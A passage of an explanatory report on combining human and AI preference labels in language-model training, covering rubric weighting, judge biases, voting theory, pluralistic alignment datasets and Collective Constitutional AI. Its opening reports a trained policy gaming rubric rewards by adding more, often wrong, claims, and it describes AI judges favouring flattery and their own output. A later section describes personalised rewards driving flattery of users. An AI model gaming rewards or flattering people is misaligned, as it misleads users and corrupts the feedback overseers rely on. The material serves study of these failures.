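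The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should include, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer about chest pain, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement that might appear beside them. The policy learned to write longer responses with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would solve the problem.

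A rubric can also omit something essential. If the chest-pain rubric left out both essential criteria, the reassuring response would get full marks and the safer one would score 0.84. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes cases where poor responses earned full reward under rubrics that a language model had written directly from the prompt.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together while training was really improving the policy. With the weak judge, they stopped converging at around the time the checkers' scores peaked, though the judge's own scores kept rising.

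### How developers combine these methods

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback began as a substitute for human preference labels and later spread to direct scoring and rubrics. Developers now often use several kinds of reward together. Of the models described earlier, DeepSeek-V4 relies on rubrics and few human annotations, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 combines an AI judge with verifiable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone. Automatic checks establish whether a final answer is right, and a rubric can penalise bad reasoning that reached the right answer by chance.

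### Can AI labellers be trusted?

AI judges often favour their own writing. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers differed from other judges' ratings by −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their answers while others greatly overrated them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. It reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models still preferred their own output to better human work.

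This bias is most harmful when a judge compares responses from different sources. In RLAIF, the policy usually writes both responses in a pair, so neither gains an advantage from who wrote it. But the judge may still prefer the response closer to its own style, and training would then move the policy towards that style.

A more general objection is that one AI labeller can repeat the same mistake across millions of labels. InstructGPT's 40 contractors had different habits, some of which would have cancelled out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, shared biases and random noise. The biases it lists include preferences for long responses, flattery and claims within a response that it is good. As with human labellers, collecting more labels removes only the noise.

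Defenders of AI feedback can reply that consistent errors are easier to find and correct. Position bias, for example, has a simple remedy, and relabelling a whole dataset after a fix is affordable. A small set of careful human labels can also reveal how an AI judge differs from people. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and are guaranteed to recover human preferences under certain conditions. This reply is strongest where people can judge the work given enough time. If careful experts share the AI's mistake, their labels won't reveal it.

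Written principles also still require good judgement, because someone has to write them. Bai and colleagues accept that they chose their 16 principles ad hoc for research, and suggest that a wider group should revise them. They argue, though, that every developer has to choose some principles, even if these stay hidden in tens of thousands of labels that nobody can read and summarise. People can criticise a short written list and change it easily.

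Nobody can tell from the list of principles exactly what the model will learn. People disagree about what a wise and ethical person would say to someone asking about abortion or assisted dying, and the principle leaves the judging model to decide. If members of the public wrote the principles, more people would have a say in the wording, but the judging model would still have to interpret it.

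## How training combines the labels of people who disagree

Labellers often disagree because they want different things, and neither clearer instructions nor written principles remove that kind of disagreement. Training still combines their labels into one score for each response. Any procedure that turns many people's preferences into a single ranking is a voting rule, so fitting a reward model is one too. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this is true even when designers mean to take no position on how to combine preferences. The rule is usually close to the Borda count, which scores each option by counting how many others each voter ranks below it and adding up those counts.

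### Five labellers and three responses

Suppose five labellers rank three responses, called red, green and blue. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The Borda count gives a response one point each time a labeller ranks it above another response. Red gets two points from each of the first two labellers and one from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red wins, although a majority ranks blue first and blue would win a head-to-head vote against either rival.

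A reward model trained on these labels also puts red first. If every labeller compares every pair, red beats green every time, and blue beats each of the others 60% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put red about 0.31 above blue, and blue about 1.24 above green. These scores predict that red beats blue 58% of the time, but it won only 40% of their comparisons. No set of scores can match all three win rates, and winning every comparison with green raises red's score.

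### Why the fitted order matches the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens whenever labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, which they call "hidden context". Examples are the labeller's identity, passing mood or instructions. Their theorem assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

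The proof is short. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of labels in which response $a$ beats response $c$, and let $r_a$ and $r_c$ be their scores. If $r_a$ rises slightly, the loss on this pair changes in proportion to $\sigma(r_a - r_c) - p(a,c)$, which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the best fit, these terms add up to zero for each response, so

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

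The right-hand side is the Borda count divided by the number of labellers (1.4 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green). Adding $\sigma(r_a - r_a)$, which is one half, to both sides turns the left-hand side into $F(r_a)$, where $F(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r_c)$ and the sum runs over all the responses. $F$ is the same function for every response and always rises with $t$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The paper also adds a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit exists, but this only adds another rising term to $F$, so the result still holds.

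The argument fails if some pairs appear more often than others. In the example, red and blue would tie if the dataset contained the red–blue comparison twice as often as each of the others. If it appeared more often than that, blue would come first, so the choice of pairs can decide which group's preference prevails.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three labellers who favour blue falsely ranked green above red, red would drop to 4 points, green would rise to 5 and blue would win with 6. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but organised users of a public comparison site might do it.

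### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that uses customers' preferences to train a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The chatbot can give response A, which leaves out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or response B, which mentions it. The 60% of customers who are well off find B slightly too long. The other 40% need the grant, and if the chatbot doesn't mention it, they may wrongly conclude that they can't afford college.

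If everyone picks the response that suits them, A wins 60% of the labels and its score is 0.41 higher than the other response's. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the two responses equally often, the target policy gives A 98% of the time. Yet if A is better by 1 unit for each well-off customer and worse by 10 units for each of the others, it is worse by 3.4 units on average.

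Collecting more labels of this kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank responses by their average benefit. They also showed that the Borda count instead converts each response's benefit to a person into a percentile among all the responses, then averages these percentiles over people. A person's last-place response therefore counts the same whether it is mildly annoying or ruinous. The advantage is that a small group with extreme preferences can't dominate the result.

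The two rankings match if people's tastes vary randomly around the average by the same amount for every response. The problem arises when some responses divide people much more than others, as the grant does.

Inconsistent labellers can improve the result. Suppose each customer chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the benefits above as scores. The well-off customers pick A only 73% of the time, because they hardly care which they get, while the others almost never pick it. A then wins about 44% of the labels, so B gets the higher score. People are less consistent when a choice matters little to them, so their labels contain information about how strong their preferences are.

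### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They assume that a response's benefit to each person lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Let $s$ be how sharply those choices follow the benefits, so that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(s(u_a - u_b))$. A method's distortion is the highest average benefit any policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit the method does achieve, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

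$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

This is 1.08 at $s = 1$, 2.5 at $s = 5$ and 5.0 at $s = 10$. The limit comes from cases in which the labels don't show which response is best. At $s = 5$, suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one response and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from that response and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison then comes out at almost exactly 50–50, so the labels provide no basis for preferring any response. But the first response has an average benefit of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

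RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about $s$ when $s$ is large, and at most the square of the formula above. With a KL constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, almost all the comparisons involve a response that the constraint stops the policy from producing often. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misorders the two other responses that the policy has to choose between. They find the same weakness in DPO. They leave open whether this exponential growth can occur when the compared responses come from the reference model, which is closer to how InstructGPT's developers collected labels.

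These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how much benefit real models lose this way. But the limit rises with $s$, which is higher when labellers choose more consistently. Reducing random error therefore may not solve the problem of combining preferences, and may make the worst case worse.

### Axioms for reward models

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no ranking rule can always respect unanimity and also rank any two options purely by how people compare those two, unless one person dictates the result. Because no rule meets every attractive condition, failing an axiom is a drawback but doesn't by itself disqualify a rule.

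Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward models against two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it should get the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should follow that ranking.

A reward model that can give any response any score ranks responses by Borda count, which respects unanimity but can override majorities, as it did with blue. Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which describe each response by a fixed list of numerical features and give each feature one weight. They proved that linear models can fail both axioms when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a broad family of similar losses.

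The proof starts from three responses with two features each, valued at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A larger group of labellers likes both features equally and ranks the responses in that order. A smaller group dislikes the first feature and ranks them in reverse. The majority is the same size on every pair, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly, which is possible only if the scores depend on the first feature alone.

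Both groups prefer a new response at (−0.01, 0.02) to the one at (0, 0). The larger group prefers it because its features add up to slightly more, and the smaller group prefers it because its first feature is lower. But the reward model gives it the lower score. Adding close pairs like this to the training data doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Two nearly identical responses get nearly identical scores, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

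Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve this. The model can still violate unanimity if its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. The networks in their proof take fixed features as input, whereas developers normally train the whole reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers of a fixed design.

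Large groups of labellers rarely agree unanimously, so this failure matters less for ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more for methods like Constitutional AI, where a few written principles take the place of labellers. A reward model could then give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy is to change the data and keep the usual loss. The difference between the two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover every direction evenly and all have the same length, a linear reward model respects unanimity. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The result applies to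 an ideal dataset, and they haven't worked out how many comparisons a real one would need.

Even with ideal data, the reward model can go against majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this is a fault. If 51% of voters want one thing and 49% want another, the larger group gets everything under the majority axiom, and a small shift in opinion would reverse the result. In many applications, a compromise may be better.

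Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and ask how much a linear reward model's scores must change to satisfy both axioms. They add a separate correction to each response's score, keeping the total correction as small as possible. These corrections can't carry over to new responses, so they also develop a version that reduces violations when the linear part is used alone. On a dataset of real people's preferences, this version produced about 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

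Cycles, such as the earlier one in which majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, limit any method that gives each response a single score. Dong and colleagues show that describing responses in more detail can reveal more cycles. A reward model with few features can't tell some responses apart. Adding features lets it distinguish them, which reduces one source of error, but also exposes conflicts that no scores can resolve. On preference data about jokes, sushi and chatbots, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

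### Near-copies

All five labellers in the colour example rank red and green next to each other, as they might rank two versions of the same response when one is slightly better. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green, which acts as a slightly worse version of red, is enough to put red first.

Language models often write several similar responses to one prompt, so preference datasets could contain many near-copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding one near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the scores that standard training produces, even with unlimited labels. This happens because a response that people usually prefer to one kind of alternative gets credit again for each copy of that alternative.

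One proposed loss reweights comparisons so that near-copies of a response share their influence. It places responses in a space where similar ones are close together. Each response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For three responses at corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response lowers the other two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

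To test this, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play labellers who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the reweighted loss, adding near-copies hardly changed the average scores. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

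Reweighting requires the developer to decide which responses count as similar and which are possible. It also gives unusual responses more influence, though some may be unusual because they are nonsense. It still follows a weighted form of the Borda count, so it doesn't recover how strongly people prefer one response to another.

### Other rules and their costs

A developer who wants majorities to win can collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) shows that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in head-to-head majority votes. The paper adds that much current practice already amounts to this, presumably because most pairs have only one label. But one person's choice is weak evidence of what a majority wants. The method also treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous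 vote, so it discards what the margin can show about the strength of the preference.

Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model based only on the majority's choice on each pair will sometimes override a unanimous preference. They therefore designed a version of the Copeland rule that fills the ranking from the top and skips any response that a linear reward couldn't place there without overriding a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms but assumes that a linear reward can describe each labeller's preferences exactly. It also takes full rankings as input, though they don't regard this as a fundamental limit.

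**Nash learning from human feedback** compares policies directly instead of scoring responses. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat on average when people compare their responses. Without that limit, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the colour example, the resulting policy always gives blue. In the cycle with A, B and C, it gives each response a third of the time, because any other mixture would lose to some other policy.

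This method achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved possible, with or without a KL limit. By definition, its policy wins at least half the time against any allowed rival, including the one with the highest average benefit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a policy with far less average benefit than its rival couldn't win that often. But the method has to predict the result of every pairing, which is more complicated than learning one score per response. It also doesn't protect minorities. If customers always pick the response that suits them, the policy leaves out the Pell Grant every time, because A wins 60–40.

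**Population-proportional methods** divide the policy's responses among groups instead. Kim et al. (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, estimate the sizes of groups with different preferences and train a policy to reflect them. If the estimates are accurate, the policy would give blue 60% of the time and red 40%. The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and a setting moves the policy gradually towards the majority winner.

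Proportional shares make more sense for a group than for someone asking a single question. A low-income student would hear about the grant only 40% of the time, and a well-off student would sometimes get information they don't want. Estimating the shares is also difficult because pairwise labels alone can't identify the types of labeller in a mixed group.

**Distributional reward models** show disagreement by predicting a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one version that predicts the mean and variance of the scores and another that predicts probabilities over a fixed set of scores. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the response.

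They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labellers judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The training data didn't indicate which judgement each label recorded. The researchers then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful responses.

| Reward model and training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
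|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the lowest 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average score. The improvement came from using the bottom of its range of scores, which penalises responses that some labellers would strongly reject. By their measure, the response itself explained less of the variation in scores for the mixed labels (0.41) than for either set alone (0.63 and 0.53), so the model had detected the hidden difference. They did not train a policy with these reward models.

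Using the lowest scores gives a dissatisfied minority close to a veto. This is useful against jailbreaks, but it could also block a correct response that a few people dislike for bad reasons. The developer still has to decide how much weight the minority gets, and the range of scores alone doesn't show whether the minority is right.

### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

Unlike voters in an election, who all vote on the same short list, each labeller sees a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and a typical response appears in only one comparison or a few. The Borda theorem therefore can't describe the scores of individual responses in a real dataset. Since reward models average over similar responses, the labels are in effect votes on kinds of response, such as long or cautious ones. The theorem is still a useful guide to how these kinds are scored, but the result depends on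 how often each kind appears and on which features the network treats as similar.

The axioms also have to apply to responses nobody has compared, because the policy will generate new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy partly address this by requiring unanimity across the whole feature space, including comparisons absent from the data. They can do this only because they assume each voter's preferences are linear.

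Labellers can also be wrong, unlike voters on a question of taste. Averaging labels is sensible when the disagreements are random mistakes about the same quality. Ge and colleagues recommend axioms for cases where people disagree because their values differ. Real datasets contain both kinds of disagreement, and a distributional reward model can't separate them, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count random mistakes as another kind of hidden context.

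Following the majority on a question of fact can be harmful. Suppose three out of five labellers believe that summers are warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun. A rule that always follows the majority would score this false explanation higher, and a policy that exactly matched the labellers' split would offer it 60% of the time.

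## Whose preferences are used, and alternatives to one average

A developer has to choose whom to ask for labels before combining them, and also has to decide whether one model should serve everyone. These decisions are separate. Even if the labellers are a representative panel, a model trained on their labels could suit only some of them. A model that adapts to each user could still start from the habits of a small, unusual group of labellers.

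### Who the labellers are

OpenAI surveyed InstructGPT's labellers, and 19 of about 40 responded. Roughly three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. OpenAI said legal reasons prevented it from choosing contractors by demographic group.

Most preference datasets come with less information than this. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that outsiders can learn little about who labels the data. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's labellers were largely white.

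*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. To see whose views the models expressed, it compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and distant misses lower the score more than near ones. For example, if half a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a great deal" scores 0.83.

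| US group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The feedback-trained model matched richer and more liberal people best, but it matched all four groups less well than the base model did. This is partly because it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people within a group disagree. All nine models matched the US public less well than any of the 60 groups did.

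OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched groups that resemble InstructGPT's labellers. The models matched people over 65 poorly, and none of those labellers were over 65. This doesn't prove that the labellers caused the slant, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs kept roughly the same pattern as the base models. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it writes in conversation.

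Later reward models don't all favour the same opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven public reward models and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The test turned scores into probabilities, so a model that scored every answer similarly would look evenly divided and would match any group that is also divided. Some of the pattern may come from this effect rather than from labellers' opinions.

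A more direct test is to train models on different people's judgements of the same responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white rather than Black participants' ratings made a difference of 4.6 points. These results show that the labellers' identity changes the model. They don't show that one group's model is better by everyone's standard, because an AI judge did the scoring.

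Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote, which discards how strongly the minority objected. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, so the extra training examples from keeping every rating are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### PRISM and the choice of panel

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the UK and US censuses. Participants chose what to discuss, but the researchers asked them to devote some conversations to their values or to controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 models responded to each opening message, and participants rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they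 wanted to record participants' own preferences. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

The ranking of models depended on who rated them and what the raters discussed. One small model from Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. These shifts are only suggestive, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

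Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 10 to 100 people, found each panel's favourite model, and checked how much the wider population liked it. Smaller panels more often chose a model that the population liked less. In the US sample, panels of 100 white people did better than representative panels if judged only by the chosen model's average rating across the population, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

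Even a perfect panel could not have found a model that most people preferred. When US participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time (choosing at random would give 25%). The models date from 2023 and differed in quality as well as style, so the figure may not hold for current ones. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

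### Why varied labellers need varied responses

Recruiting people with different values adds little if the responses they compare express the same ones. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Let $s$ be how religious a response is, $w$ how much a labeller values that, and $q$ the value of everything else about the response. The difference between two scores is then

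$$r_A - r_B = w(s_A - s_B) + (q_A - q_B)$$

If both responses are secular, $s_A = s_B$ and $w$ has no effect on the comparison. A religious labeller and a secular one who agree about warmth and length would then give the same labels, so we couldn't tell them apart however many of these comparisons we collected.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this problem is common. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among a model's default response and three others that the researchers had selected to express different values. The values varied along two dimensions from international surveys: secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

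People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but the 21 language models did not. In English, nearly all the models' responses were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of participants' preferences. On average, 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included a traditional one. If the four responses were independent, that would mean about one response in 25 was traditional. Making the choice of words more random didn't reliably increase the variety of responses.

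The researchers instead asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with one emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%. The models could already express these values but rarely did so by default.

Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, the dataset in which Movva and colleagues later found disagreement over bulleted lists. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labellers in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, by contrast, came from 115 labellers and is entirely in English. For 2,582 of Community Alignment's prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can see directly how opinions differ. Its labellers also explained 44% of their choices.

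### Four alternatives to a single average

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to serve people with different values. A fourth is to learn a separate reward for each user, though *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a form of adapting to a viewpoint. Suppose a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, and 30% of the population thinks it is.

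| Approach | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Show several reasonable views | Sets out the main positions in one response |
| Adapt to a stated viewpoint | Answers as a Buddhist or a utilitarian would, if the user asks for that |
| Match the population's spread | Says that it is wrong in 30% of conversations |
| Learn a reward for each user | Infers from this user's earlier choices which answer they would prefer |

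A model can show several reasonable views, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. Asking for diverse responses is a simple way to start, and the fourfold rise in traditional responses shows that it can widen the range. The model then has to combine the views. An earlier method used several models trained on different communities and another to summarise their views, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do the whole task.

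Deciding which views are reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues count as reasonable any answer that a large part of the population would accept, unless the developer adds further restrictions. This could admit popular mistakes, such as the earlier one about why summers are warmer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models state how much support each view has, but warn that current models do this poorly.

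**Adapting to a stated viewpoint.** Telling a model whom to represent has had limited success. When Santurkar and colleagues prompted models to answer as members of particular groups, most of the models matched those groups somewhat better, but none of the gaps between groups disappeared.

Training can do more if the responses vary enough. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge label responses by how well they expressed a chosen value, then trained Llama models on the labels. When the responses were sampled in the usual way, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals about as often as chance. When the responses were deliberately varied, the trained models won around 70–90% of the time. The same judge supplied the labels and chose the winners, so the experiment shows that the models learned the judge's interpretation of each value, but it didn't test whether people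 who hold those values preferred the results.

Matching the spread of preferences in a population is useful for simulating a survey, but less useful for advising one person. Ordinary preference training works against it, because without a KL penalty the model learns to always give the answer the majority prefers, even if the majority is narrow.

Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal how preferences are spread across a population. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison is tied, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But A is the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second. The population-proportional method from Kim et al. therefore works with every set of population shares that fits the comparisons.

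**Learning a reward for each user.** Training a whole reward model on one person's labels would usually require too many of them. A common solution is to learn a few shared reward functions $r_k$ and estimate only the weight $w_{u,k}$ that user $u$ gives to each:

$$r_u(y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(y)$$

In the earlier college example, one shared function might reward brevity and another might reward information about financial aid. A few choices by a low-income student could show that the student gives more weight to financial aid. The chatbot would then mention the Pell Grant to that student without lengthening its responses to everyone else. Datasets for this purpose need many choices from each person. The median labeller made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM.

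Even a standard reward model can encourage some personalisation. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only a demographic detail in each prompt and used a Skywork reward model to score identical responses. Scores were systematically higher when the detail was "white" or "male". Raising the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount wouldn't affect training, but the reward model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring. Reinforcement learning would therefore encourage the policy to treat groups differently even if no user had asked for that.

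### The case for and against personalisation

The best argument for personalisation is that many preferences affect only the user. If a religious mourner wants a prayer and a secular one doesn't, giving both the same compromise helps neither. Models' responses also reflect a narrow range of values, so the default is not neutral. Users who share those values already get a model that suits them, while others have to keep correcting it.

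But people can prefer things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention users who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. A personalised reward could also make a model flatter users more. In ordinary training, labels from people who value correction can offset labels from those who prefer agreement. A reward based only on one user's approval lacks that offset, and that user is often judging responses to their own beliefs.

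Santurkar and colleagues warn that adapting models to people's opinions could create echo chambers and increase polarisation. This is a particular risk if a model selects evidence to suit the user without the user's knowledge. Someone who requests the strongest conservative case for a policy knows the answer will be one-sided, but if the model has learned to leave out liberal arguments without being asked, the user may think they have heard both sides.

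Satisfying a user's preference may also harm people who had no part in the conversation. For example, a landlord might want help rejecting tenants because of their ethnicity.

Another problem with personalising by demographic group is that group members disagree. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Knowing that a user is conservative or Black therefore does little to predict how they would judge a particular response. It is safer to infer preferences from what the user asks for or chooses.

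These objections mostly support limits on personalisation, which Sorensen and colleagues also favour. In the chest-pain example, a model could adapt its tone to a frightened user but should still mention heart disease. Other limits are much harder to agree on, such as how far a model should go along with a user's views on abortion or assisted dying, but someone still has to set them for everybody.

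### Asking the public for principles

Constitutional AI can be used to consult the public about such rules, since people can propose principles instead of labelling thousands of responses. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this with 1,002 US adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools couldn't account for race. The researchers also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot.

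Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting examples, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before writing a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

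Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree in group 1}) \times P(\text{agree in group 2})$$

If the larger group contains 65% of participants, a statement supported by 98% of that group and half of the smaller one has 81% support overall. But its consensus score is 0.49, well below the cut-off of 0.723. Even a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and narrowly fail. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

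*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus score reduces the majority's control by giving the smaller group almost a veto. But a minority spread across both groups could still lose every vote, and a rule that matters greatly to a few people can't pass unless most others support it.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

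Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human labels about helpfulness. The models performed almost equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of stereotypes. Human evaluators slightly favoured Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

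The models also handled controversial questions differently. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public model declined to take a side more often, so its answers matched the views of every US political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points. Training a model on rules the public chose therefore does not necessarily make its answers match the public's opinions more closely.

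The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it much less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully the model follows the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) identified the same gap in research on Constitutional AI generally.

### Experts or the public

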